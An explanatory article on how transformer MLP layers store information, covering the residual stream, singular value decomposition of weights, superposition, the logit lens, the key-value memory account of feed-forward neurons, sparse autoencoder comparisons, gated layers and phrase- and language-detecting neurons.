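# How transformer MLP layers store information, and what the singular values of their weights show

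## MLP layers, the residual stream and the singular value decomposition

Most current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks that share the same design. Each block contains an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which many papers call the feed-forward layer. After the last block, the unembedding matrix converts each vector into a score for every token that could come next.

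MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *Non-Expanding Gated Continued Fraction Architecture for Feedforward Layers in Language Models* (2026) reports that they still hold most of the parameters in current designs, including mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many smaller MLPs. Much of what a model has learned is therefore probably stored in these weights. Researchers ask what form it is stored in, and whether the weights' singular values, a standard summary of a matrix, reveal any of its structure.

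### The transformer block

The model keeps a vector of width d, called the residual stream, at each token position. It starts as the token's embedding. Every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and all the outputs so far. According to Elhage and colleagues, the stream does no processing of its own, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer subtracts it. GPT-2 medium, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers in this field often study, has d = 1,024 and 24 blocks.

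An attention layer moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, projects their vectors, and adds the weighted sum of the projections to the token's residual stream. The MLP layer works on each position separately.

Leaving out constant offsets (biases) and the normalisation step that rescales the stream before each layer, the MLP layer computes

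$$y = W_{out}\, f(W_{in}\, x).$$

Here x is the residual stream at one position. In GPT-2 medium, $W_{in}$ has 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns, so $W_{in}x$ is a list of 4,096 numbers. The function f acts on each number separately. In the original transformer, f was the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. GPT-2 uses the GELU, a similar but smooth function. $W_{out}$ has 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns, so it turns the result back into a list of 1,024 numbers, which the model adds to the residual stream.

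Each coordinate of the hidden vector $f(W_{in}x)$ is a neuron. Each neuron has a key vector, which is a row of $W_{in}$, and a value vector, which is a column of $W_{out}$. The dot product of the key vector with $x$ determines how strongly the neuron fires, and the neuron adds its value vector to the residual stream in proportion to how strongly it fires. The two matrices together contain about 8.4 million weights per block. The attention layer's four 1,024 by 1,024 matrices contain about 4.2 million in total, so the MLP layer has about two-thirds of the block's weights.

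Most current models use a gated variant with a third matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several versions, and the one that caught on, SwiGLU, computes

$$y = W_{out}\,\big[\,\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{gate}\,x)\odot (W_{up}\,x)\,\big],$$

where SiLU(z) is z times the sigmoid of z (a curve that rises from 0 to 1) and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. A neuron now takes two dot products with the stream, and their product, after one of them has gone through the nonlinearity, sets how strongly it fires. To keep the comparison fair, Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048. Log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. Shazeer had no explanation to offer and credited "divine benevolence".

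*Prox* (2026) calls SwiGLU the most widely adopted gated variant and lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among its users; *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2. Shazeer kept the number of weights in the gated layer equal to that in the plain layer, but modern gated layers are larger. *Deep Kernel Fusion for Transformers* (2026) gives their hidden width as 3.5 to 4 times d, so each has at least 10.5 d² weights, compared with 8 d² for the plain layer with 4d neurons. GPT-2 uses the plain layer, so findings about its neurons need to be checked before they are applied to gated models.

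### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is a recognisable property of the input, such as "this text is in French" or "this token ends a date". Most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated features, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Neurons that respond to only one feature seem to be rare.

One explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly orthogonal. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. One network was trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them, with a ReLU at the output. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. It represented more of them, at oblique angles,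 when the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually zero. A linear network of the same shape never did this.

Sparsity matters because a network that stores more features than it has dimensions can recover the wrong features when several are active at once. Suppose five features are stored as unit vectors in the plane, spaced 72° apart. If only feature 1 is active, the stored vector is feature 1's unit vector, and its dot products with the five unit vectors are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and applying a ReLU leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the other four, so rescaling recovers the input exactly. If features 1 and 3 are both active, the stored vector is the sum of their unit vectors, and the dot products are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5. The same subtraction and ReLU then leave a positive value only for feature 2, which was inactive. This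 kind of error is called interference, and a network can tolerate it if features are active together rarely enough.

Interference is unusually severe in the example because it has only two dimensions. In 1,024 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about 1/32 in magnitude, so many directions fit with little interference between each pair. This would be useful in the residual stream of GPT-2 medium, where the 98,304 neurons in the 24 MLP layers all write into the same 1,024 dimensions. This doesn't establish that trained language models store features this way, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy results to real networks.

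### Vocabulary projection

If individual neurons are hard to interpret, another option is to examine how a vector in the residual stream affects the model's predictions. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the final stream vector into token scores. Vocabulary projection applies $W_U$ to another vector of width d and ranks the tokens by score. If "Paris", "Lyon" and "Marseille" rank highest for a neuron's value vector, the natural interpretation is that the neuron pushes the prediction towards French cities when it fires.

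The technique began in 2020, when the blogger nostalgebraist applied the unembedding to the residual stream between blocks and named the method the logit lens. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended it to the weights themselves, including key vectors and attention matrices, mostly in GPT-2 medium. Their approach ignores normalisation and biases, and it formally requires the output stage to be a single matrix, as it is in GPT-2 but not in BERT, which puts a small nonlinear network before that matrix.

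The larger assumption is that intermediate layers use the same coordinates as the output layer. This holds for the last MLP layer because its output goes straight to the unembedding, so $W_U W_{out}$ gives each neuron's effect on the scores, apart from normalisation. A vector that block 6 adds also reaches the unembedding through the residual stream, but eighteen more blocks read it first. They add their own outputs in response, and may use the vector for something other than a prediction. The projection includes only the vector's direct contribution to the scores, not its effects through later blocks.

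How well the assumption holds varies a lot between models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but fails on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average token distribution was 4 to 5 bits away from the model's real one. On the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models of very different sizes differ by only 0.0068 bits.

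Their remedy, the tuned lens, trains a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer ℓ, and applies the unembedding to $A_\ell h + b_\ell$ instead of the stream vector h. It consistently predicted the next token much better, which suggests that not every layer shares the output's coordinates. Some of that gain could come from the offset alone, which approximates the average output of the skipped layers, and the matrix might also approximate some of the computation those layers do. But Belrose and colleagues also measured the covariance of the stream directly and found that it drifts steadily with depth, often with a sharp change at the final layer. A correction trained for one layer usually worked only slightly worse on its neighbours, so the coordinates seem to shift gradually.

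*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the learned correction as the identity plus a matrix, so the plain logit lens is the special case where that matrix is zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the tokens produced by even a well-aligned lens show at most what someone could recover from the vector, which may differ from what the model later uses. Vocabulary projections of GPT-2's weights are thus decent evidence, better in late layers than in early ones, but such projections are weak evidence for a model on which nobody has checked the lens.

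### The singular value decomposition

Both projections and neurons look at an MLP matrix one vector at a time. The singular value decomposition describes what the whole matrix does. Any matrix W can be written as

$$W = U S V^T = s_1 u_1 v_1^T + s_2 u_2 v_2^T + \dots$$

The right singular vectors $v_i$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The same is true of the left singular vectors $u_i$. The singular values $s_i$ are non-negative numbers in decreasing order. Applied to an input $x$, each term takes the dot product of $x$ with $v_i$, multiplies it by $s_i$, and outputs that multiple of $u_i$.

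Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^T W = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 20 \\ 20 & 25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The right singular vectors are the eigenvectors of $W^TW$, and the singular values are the square roots of its eigenvalues. By symmetry the eigenvectors are $v_1 = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $v_2 = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalues 45 and 5. So $s_1 = \sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$ and $s_2 = \sqrt5 \approx 2.24$. To find the output directions, apply W to each $v_i$ and divide by $s_i$, which gives $u_1 = (1,3)/\sqrt{10}$ and $u_2 = (3,-1)/\sqrt{10}$. Multiplying out the two terms recovers the matrix:

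$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 4.5 & 4.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -1.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first term is the best approximation to W that uses only one such term. The squared singular values, 45 and 5, add up to 50, which is also the sum of the squared entries of W (9 + 16 + 25). The first term therefore accounts for 90% of that sum.

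The decomposition is ambiguous in two ways. Flipping the signs of $u_i$ and $v_i$ together leaves the matrix unchanged. If two singular values are equal, we can also rotate their two left singular vectors within the plane they span, and their two right singular vectors by the same angle within theirs, without changing the matrix. So when two singular values are nearly equal, a little noise in the matrix can thoroughly mix their vectors.

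Each MLP weight matrix has one set of singular vectors in the residual stream and another in the space of neurons. The residual-stream vectors are the right singular vectors of $W_{in}$, which reads from the stream, and the left singular vectors of $W_{out}$, which writes to it. They have dimension d, so they can be projected onto the vocabulary.

### What the spectrum keeps and what it discards

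The singular value spectrum is the list $s_1, s_2, \dots$ without the singular vectors, so it leaves out the matrix's input and output directions. It shows how strongly the matrix acts along those directions, including whether a few dominate or many contribute about equally, and how many contribute at all. This is enough to compare a trained matrix with a purely random one, whose spectrum follows a known curve, the Marchenko-Pastur law. For $W_{in}$ in GPT-2 medium, the spectrum has 1,024 numbers and the matrix has 4,194,304 entries.

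The loss has a precise form. Let Q and R be orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths or angles. Then

$$Q W R^T = (QU)\, S\, (RV)^T.$$

QU and RV each still have perpendicular columns of length one, so the right-hand side is a singular value decomposition of the new matrix, with the same S. In the example, a quarter turn of the output gives the matrix with rows (−4, −5) and (3, 0). This matrix sends every nonzero input to a different output than the original did, but its singular values are still √45 and √5. The diagonal matrix with √45 and √5 on its diagonal also has these singular values, although it does not mix the coordinates.

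Ignoring the choice of basis does little harm on the residual side, because the model's outputs stay the same if the residual stream and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it are rotated to match. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this on a model with 200 million parameters in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They first replaced the standard normalisation step, which treats coordinates individually, with one that does not, and performance stayed the same. They then applied random rotations, which changed the test loss of about 3.02 by less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

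Still, the individual coordinates of a trained stream are not quite arbitrary. In a typical layer of the original model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took on extreme values. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed this to Adam, the training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate. The rotated models show that the network does not need this alignment to work.

The neuron side is different, because f acts on each neuron separately and a rotation mixes the neurons before f is applied. Suppose two neurons have inputs (1, −1). A ReLU turns these into (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45°, they become (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Replacing $W_{in}$ with $QW_{in}$ therefore generally changes what the layer computes, even with a compensating rotation in $W_{out}$, although each matrix keeps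 the same singular values. Reordering the neurons does not change the output if $W_{out}$ is reordered to match.

In a gated layer, doubling one neuron's row of $W_{up}$ and halving its column of $W_{out}$ generally changes the singular values of both matrices. The layer's output stays the same for every input because the two factors cancel. The same holds for $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$ in a plain ReLU layer, but not with GPT-2's GELU. Having the same singular values is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two layers to compute the same function.

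## The MLP layer as a key-value memory

A common account of how an MLP layer stores information treats the layer as a memory and each neuron as one entry in it. Part of this account is algebra that holds for every MLP layer, and the rest is a claim about what training puts into the weights.

### The layer as a sum over neurons

If $k_i$ is the key vector of neuron i and $v_i$ is its value vector, a plain layer with m neurons computes

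$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i .$$

This is the formula from the previous section with the matrix products written out neuron by neuron. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, set it beside a neural memory, a component that Sukhbaatar and colleagues described in 2015:

$$\mathrm{MN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i\,v_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(x\cdot k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(x\cdot k_j)} .$$

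The neural memory takes the dot product of x with every key, uses the softmax function to turn the results into positive weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. The MLP layer differs only in the function it applies to the dot products.

A neural memory applies a softmax across all its keys, while an MLP layer with ReLU computes each key's coefficient separately. Suppose three keys have dot products of 2, 1 and −1 with the input. The softmax weights are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, while the ReLU coefficients are 2, 1 and 0. Adding a fourth key with a dot product of 3 lowers the first three softmax weights to about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.01 but doesn't change their ReLU coefficients. A neural memory therefore always returns a weighted average of its values, whereas an MLP layer can return a weighted sum of hundreds of values, or zero if no key has a positive dot product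 with the input.

*Traveling Words* (2023) describes how the normalisation step before the layer places its inputs on a hypersphere. If we ignore the learned scale and offset that follow, all inputs have the same length, so how strongly a given neuron fires depends only on the angle between the input and that neuron's key.

The sum over neurons describes any network with two weight matrices and a function between them that acts on each coordinate separately. This is true even when the weights are random, so it isn't evidence that a trained layer stores anything in particular. In 2019 Sukhbaatar and colleagues used the same observation to move the MLP's parameters into the attention layer as extra memory entries. The modified model worked, but Geva and colleagues noted that this reveals little about what ordinary MLP layers do.

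"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" makes the testable conjecture that each key captures a pattern, or a set of patterns, in the text so far, and that the matching value represents the distribution of tokens that follow the pattern. In the paper's illustration, one key activates on text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value puts most of the probability on "while".

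### What the keys respond to

Geva and colleagues used a 16-layer language model that Baevski and Auli had trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. The model has 247 million parameters and 4,096 ReLU neurons per layer, or 65,536 in total.

They ran the model on every prefix of every sentence in the training text. (The prefixes of "I love dogs" are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".) They randomly chose ten neurons in each layer, 160 in total, and collected the 25 prefixes on which each neuron fired most strongly. For each neuron, a graduate student in natural language processing listed every pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25 prefixes and marked it as shallow, such as a repeated phrase, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

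The annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6 per neuron. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. A neuron in layer 1 fired on prefixes ending in "substitutes". One in layer 13 fired on prefixes that stop partway through a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 fired on text about television shows. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns were more common from layer 10 up.

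A second test supports this split. The researchers took 1,600 neurons, removed one token from each neuron's top 50 prefixes, and measured how much the neuron's activation changed. Removing the last token generally changed it more than removing the first, but had less effect in the upper layers, where the prefixes also shared a last word less often.

The annotation study didn't include random directions as a control. Similar texts tend to have similar residual stream vectors, so the prefixes furthest along a random direction would probably share some patterns too. Without this control, we can't tell how much of the result comes from the trained keys.

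### What the values predict

Geva and colleagues applied vocabulary projection to each value vector and took its top token. They compared this with the token that followed the training prefix on which the neuron fired most strongly. The two tokens almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the agreement rate rose quickly, to 3.5%.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" compares the 3.5% agreement rate, which is only about 143 neurons in a layer, with the 0.0004% expected from a uniformly random choice from the vocabulary. That baseline is too easy to beat, because a few words account for much of any text. If many values promote common words, they will often match the next token by luck. A fairer baseline would pair each value with the trigger of some other neuron.

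An exact match with a single example is a strict test, though. In later layers, the correct next token ranked higher in the value's list, even where it did not come first. Of the 100 value vectors that gave the highest probability to their top token, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the top token matched what followed at least one of the neuron's 50 strongest triggers. Some of these matched almost always, such as one that predicted "part" and was correct for 92% of its triggers, including "owing in large part". Another predicted "jail" and was correct for 4%.

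A layer's output also depends on many neurons at once. Geva and colleagues tested 4,000 prefixes from held-out text and found that a typical prefix activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. They then compared the top token of the layer's whole output with the top token of each value vector. In every layer, at least about 68% of the outputs matched no value vector. Some of the remaining matches are probably coincidences, since an output could match any of 4,096 value vectors. When there was a match, the token was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time, and the prefix had fewer than five tokens 43% of the time. They suggested that single neurons may store very common patterns, while other predictions require a combination of neurons.

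When the layer's output was added to the residual stream, the stream's top token usually stayed the same. When it changed, it rarely became the MLP layer's own top token, and usually became one that neither the stream nor the layer had ranked first. So at most a minority of neurons, mainly in the upper layers, have values that can be described as holding the next token.

### From next tokens to concepts

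The sequel, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), made the looser claim that a value vector raises the scores of a group of related tokens, which need not include the actual next token.

Let $e_w$ be the row of the unembedding matrix for token w, and let $m_i = f(x\cdot k_i)$ be the strength with which neuron i fires. If the model made its prediction directly from the stream at this point, adding the neuron's output would give

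$$p(w) \propto \exp(e_w\cdot x)\,\exp(m_i\, e_w\cdot v_i).$$

The neuron multiplies the unnormalised probability of each token $w$ by $\exp(m_i\, e_w\cdot v_i)$. The score $e_w\cdot v_i$ depends only on the weights, so it ranks the vocabulary the same way for every input. The coefficient $m_i$ depends on the text and determines the size of the effect. With $m_i = 2$ and a score of 0.5, the factor is about 2.7.

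Annotators looked at the top 30 tokens for ten randomly chosen value vectors per layer, in the Wikipedia model and in the 12-layer version of GPT-2. They counted a concept if it fitted at least four tokens. This time, random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones served as a control. In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the top tokens belonged to a concept, against 22.7% for the random vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%. For semantic concepts alone, they were 24.9% and 4%, a larger ratio but about the same gap in percentage points. One GPT-2 value vector promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi".

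The annotators found concepts in all layers, including the early ones where the 2020 test showed almost no agreement with the next token. These results are compatible because a vector can promote food words without predicting which word comes next.

Geva and colleagues also examined how a token reaches the top of the ranking. In GPT-2 medium, they averaged a token's scores from the ten most influential neurons in a layer. The average was 1.3 for tokens that rose to first place and stayed there, and 0.1 for tokens that lost first place. The layer therefore seems to work mostly by raising tokens' scores, and a token loses first place when another token's score rises above its own. In the last few layers, however, some neurons strongly lower the leading token's score.

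The researchers also found causal evidence by intervening on GPT-2. They chose ten value vectors whose top tokens included reassuring words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their coefficients at 3 while the model continued 1,225 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, but the model became somewhat worse at predicting text, with perplexity rising from 21.7 to 25.3. Ten vectors chosen with an automatic toxicity grader lowered the share only to 52.7%.

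This is decent evidence that adding a value vector changes the output as we'd expect from its top tokens. It is weaker evidence about what the neurons normally do, because they don't usually fire at the same high level on every token.

### Reading the keys without running the model

The 2020 and 2022 papers projected value vectors onto the vocabulary, but not keys. Dar and colleagues projected both, so we can compare what a neuron responds to with what it promotes. A key's projection onto a token is its dot product with that token's embedding, so it shows how strongly the neuron would respond if the residual stream held only that embedding.

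In GPT-2 medium, a neuron's key and value shared more of their top 100 tokens than a key and value from different neurons in the same layer. The shared tokens often concerned one topic, such as months or organs. But only about 5% of neurons had an overlap of at least 15%.

Low overlap between a neuron's key and value isn't evidence against the 2020 conjecture, because a key that detects "sentenced to twenty days in" shouldn't resemble a value that promotes "jail". High overlap suggests that the neuron instead responds to a topic and makes other words on that topic more likely.

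Dar and colleagues fine-tuned the top three layers of the smallest GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then projected the weight changes onto the vocabulary. Changes to the keys often gave words like "masterpiece" and "incompetence", but changes to the values did not. This is surprising if the values hold the readable content. It may be because the classifier no longer produces its output through the unembedding matrix, so fine-tuning didn't favor changes that correspond to words.

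The experiments in these papers mostly used models with under 400 million parameters and plain MLP layers. Later work tested the idea on larger, gated models and compared it with a rival method.

### Are neurons as interpretable as sparse autoencoder features?

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers use it to try to recover features that superposition has mixed together. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) asked whether these features are any better than the neurons the model already has.

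They compared the two in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-2 and Pythia-70M, using existing autoencoders and a benchmark called SAEBench. Five of its measures are the most relevant here:

- Auto-interpretation: GPT-4o writes a description of a unit from its activations, and then uses the description to predict which of 14 new texts activate the unit.
- Sparse probing: a simple classifier uses a few units to detect a property such as sentiment.
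- Absorption: this measures how much a simple concept, such as "starts with S", spills over into additional units. Lower is better.
- Spurious correlation removal: deleting 20 units should separate two properties that occur together in the data, such as gender and profession.
- Isolation: editing one attribute of an entity, such as Japan's continent, should leave its other attributes unchanged.

The table gives the scores for a middle layer of two models, together with scores for a randomly initialised network.

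| Measure | Gemma-2-2B: neurons | Autoencoder | Random network | Llama-3.1-8B: neurons | Autoencoder | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-interpretation | 0.710 | 0.782 | 0.679 | 0.751 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Sparse probing | 0.827 | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.876 | 0.879 | 0.837 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.097 | 0.002 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.041 | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.048 | 0.219 | 0.053 |
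| Isolation | 0.952 | 0.985 | – | 0.955 | 0.993 | – |

Ye and colleagues concluded that neurons and autoencoder features are about equally interpretable, because the differences are mostly small compared with the variation between layers and random seeds. They acknowledged that autoencoder features did slightly but consistently better on auto-interpretation and spurious correlation removal.

The gap between the neurons and the autoencoder looks larger when both are compared with the random network. On auto-interpretation in Gemma, the neurons score 0.031 above the random network and the autoencoder scores 0.103 above it, more than three times as much. In Llama the margins are 0.095 and 0.161. The neurons' excellent absorption scores also mean little, because a random network scores almost as well. Units may score well on absorption because none of them cleanly represents a feature such as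 "starts with S", which leaves nothing to absorb.

The auto-interpretation scores in the table are also all lower than the score for answering "no" every time. Exactly two of the 14 texts activate the unit, so always answering "no" would be right in 12 of 14 cases, or 0.857. The scores may still rank methods correctly, but a score of 0.71 doesn't mean that GPT-4o interpreted 71% of the neurons correctly.

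One of the researchers also judged 50 neurons and 50 autoencoder features from Gemma-2-2B, reading the ten texts that activated each one most strongly without knowing which method it came from. The researcher found no clear pattern for 36 of the neurons and 35 of the features. By this test the two methods are about equally interpretable, mainly because most neurons and most features showed no clear pattern. With one annotator and 50 samples per method, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

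This looks very different from the 2020 result, in which annotators found a pattern for every neuron. However, the two studies used different models and different standards. In 2020, a pattern counted if it occurred in three of 25 prefixes, and one neuron could have several patterns, whereas the 2025 annotator gave each unit a single overall judgement.

Methods with similar scores can also find different things. Ye and colleagues compared the neurons' value vectors with the output vectors of a transcoder, a sparse network trained to predict the MLP layer's output from its input. Only 5.7% of the 9,216 neurons had a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.9), while 41% had nothing above 0.3. In samples of 50, the annotator could interpret 23 of the neurons with a close match but only 9 of those without any. The comparison doesn't show whether the transcoder split mixed neurons into simpler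 parts or invented features that the layer doesn't use.

### One pattern per key, one meaning per value

Annotators in the 2020 study found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, so a literal reading of "one pattern per key" was already wrong. The conjecture can still be defended because it explicitly allowed each key a set of patterns. In one published example, a neuron in layer 5 fires mainly on prefixes that end in "press", and a few of those prefixes are also about the news media. These patterns are so closely related that it would be too strict to call them separate memories.

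The selection of prefixes is a more serious problem, because the annotators read only the 25 that activated each neuron most strongly. If 10% to 50% of neurons are active on a typical prefix, the average neuron is active on the same share of prefixes, which would be at least 10 million in a corpus of this size. Patterns in the top 25 are weak evidence about the millions of weaker activations, which also add to the output.

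One reply is that strong activations matter most, and weak ones may be mostly noise. In one version of their comparison, Ye and colleagues kept only the ten most active neurons for each token. These strong activations were easier to describe, and the auto-interpretation score in Gemma rose from 0.710 to 0.772, close to the autoencoder's 0.782. However, the ten neurons reproduced only 16% of the variance in the layer's output (24% in Llama), and their sparse probing score fell to 0.768, below that of the random network.

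*MemoryLLM* (2026) raises a different objection. Earlier layers have already mixed context into the vector that a key is compared with, so the same token can activate different neurons in different sentences, and finding a neuron's triggers requires a laborious search through text. This is a real practical difficulty, but it doesn't refute the conjecture, because a neuron that detects semantic patterns has to depend on context.

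The evidence for one meaning per value is mixed too. In the 2022 study, the top tokens of a value vector expressed 1.5 concepts on average in the Wikipedia model and 1.1 in GPT-2, but 45% of the top tokens in the Wikipedia model and 63% in GPT-2 fitted no concept. Geva and colleagues replied that these figures underestimate the number of concepts, since annotators see rare words and word fragments without context. That is plausible, but it would also apply to the random vectors.

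They acknowledged that value vectors might combine to produce meanings that none has separately, but chose to study them one at a time because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of vectors and the layer's summed output is harder to interpret. When concepts consisting of stop words or punctuation are excluded, 55.1% of the top tokens of single value vectors in the Wikipedia model fitted a concept, compared with 19.7% for whole-layer outputs.

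This is a good reason to start with single neurons, but it isn't evidence that the model uses them one at a time. The 68% of outputs that matched no single value suggest that it usually combines them. If a fact is spread across many neurons, or if singular vectors are better units, reading values one by one will miss part of what the layer stores.

The conjecture also assumes that projecting the values onto the vocabulary shows what they store. Geva and colleagues called this assumption naive in 2020 and suggested that lower layers might use a different space from the output. The tuned lens results in the previous section make that likely for many models. So a value whose vocabulary projection looks meaningless may still hold information that later layers use.

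If, as that reply allows, a value may contain anything that a later layer can use, vocabulary projection can no longer count against the conjecture that the MLP is a memory. The conjecture is then only that each neuron responds to something and adds something, which is true of every MLP by algebra. Some neurons also seem to regulate the residual stream rather than store content, and "memory" describes these poorly even if their effects are clear.

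### Gated layers

If $g_i$ is neuron i's row of $W_{gate}$ and $u_i$ its row of $W_{up}$, a gated layer computes

$$y = \sum_i \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x)\,v_i .$$

This is still a weighted sum of value vectors, so everything about projecting values still applies. The key is less clearly defined. *MemoryLLM* treats the up-projection as the key, while Ye and colleagues use the term for the matrix inside the SiLU, which here is $W_{gate}$. Neither choice is wrong, but when the neuron fires depends on both vectors.

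The sign of the coefficient causes more problems for the key-value interpretation. Suppose $g_i\cdot x = 2$, so the SiLU factor is about 1.76. The neuron then adds about 1.76 times its value vector if $u_i\cdot x = 1$, and subtracts the same amount if $u_i\cdot x = -1$. So if adding a neuron's value vector makes French cities more likely, the same neuron could make them less likely in another context. A ReLU neuron can't do this because its coefficient is never negative, and GELU coefficients only go slightly below zero.

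A defender of the memory account can define a neuron's pattern as the texts that give it a large coefficient, which doesn't require a single key vector. Ye and colleagues in effect used this definition when they tested Gemma and Llama, and their scores roughly indicate how well the account holds for those models. Applying the definition requires running the model on a lot of text, and strongly positive and strongly negative coefficients should probably count as separate cases. An interpretation based only on the weights, like that of Dar and colleagues, has to consider both of the neuron's input vectors together.

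*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sorts neurons into six classes by the angles between their two input vectors and their output vector. One class, the depletion neurons, removes the gate vector's direction from the residual stream.

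## Pattern detectors that write to the residual stream

Another account of MLP layers treats each neuron as a detector. The neuron computes whether a condition holds, such as "this text is in French" or "the previous token contains a comma", and if so adds a fixed direction to the residual stream for later layers to use. The equation is the same as in the memory account, where a neuron returns content about a particular item from the training data, such as "Austin" for the capital of Texas. A detector instead computes a feature that also holds for inputs the model has never seen.

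Only behaviour on new inputs can show whether a neuron is a memory or a pattern detector. Rewording a question is not enough, because a memory may tolerate rewording. A neuron that helps produce "Austin" in answer to a newly worded question could therefore still be a memory. But no memory can supply the capital of a country founded after training ended, whereas a French detector should fire on French sentences written after training.

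### A neuron for a fixed phrase

GPT-style models split "social security" into two tokens, although the phrase means something that neither word means alone. In principle, one neuron can detect the phrase if an attention layer has copied information about the previous token into the residual stream at "security". Suppose the neuron's key has a dot product of 1 with the direction for "the previous token is social" and 1 with the direction for "the current token is security". With a bias of −1.5 before its ReLU, the neuron outputs 0.5 when both directions are present and zero when only one is.

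Trained models seem to use a messier version of this. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse probes, which are classifiers that use only a few neurons, to recognise 21 two-word phrases and ignore the same words in other pairs. Many single neurons did this almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also fired on a large variety of unrelated phrases.

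"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" describes three neurons in one layer that each responded to "social security" but also to many other things, some of them more strongly. The sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other token combination observed. This works if the neurons share few other triggers. For example, if each neuron outputs 1 for "social security" and at most 2 for anything else, and no other phrase activates more than one of them, the sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 2 otherwise. A neuron in a later layer can compute this sum if its key has the same positive dot product with all three value vectors.

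Two-token phrases suit superposition well because only one can end at a given token. Features for different phrases therefore can't be active together, which avoids the interference described earlier.

This case doesn't show which account is right. Under both, the neurons would fire when "social security" appears in a new sentence, because the condition for firing is itself a stored string. The accounts differ on what the neurons write, which could be facts about pensions or just a marker that the two tokens form a unit, but the probes measured only when the neurons fire. Gurnee and colleagues favour the marker, and believe that a main function of early layers is to merge tokens into a much larger vocabulary of words and phrases.

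### A neuron for French text

"This text is in French" is a better test because it covers an unlimited number of sentences. Gurnee and colleagues used transcripts of the European Parliament to find single neurons that fire on French tokens and rarely on anything else. Setting one to zero in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and had almost no effect on other languages. In the largest model, removing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. That model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smallest, so other neurons probably detect French too.

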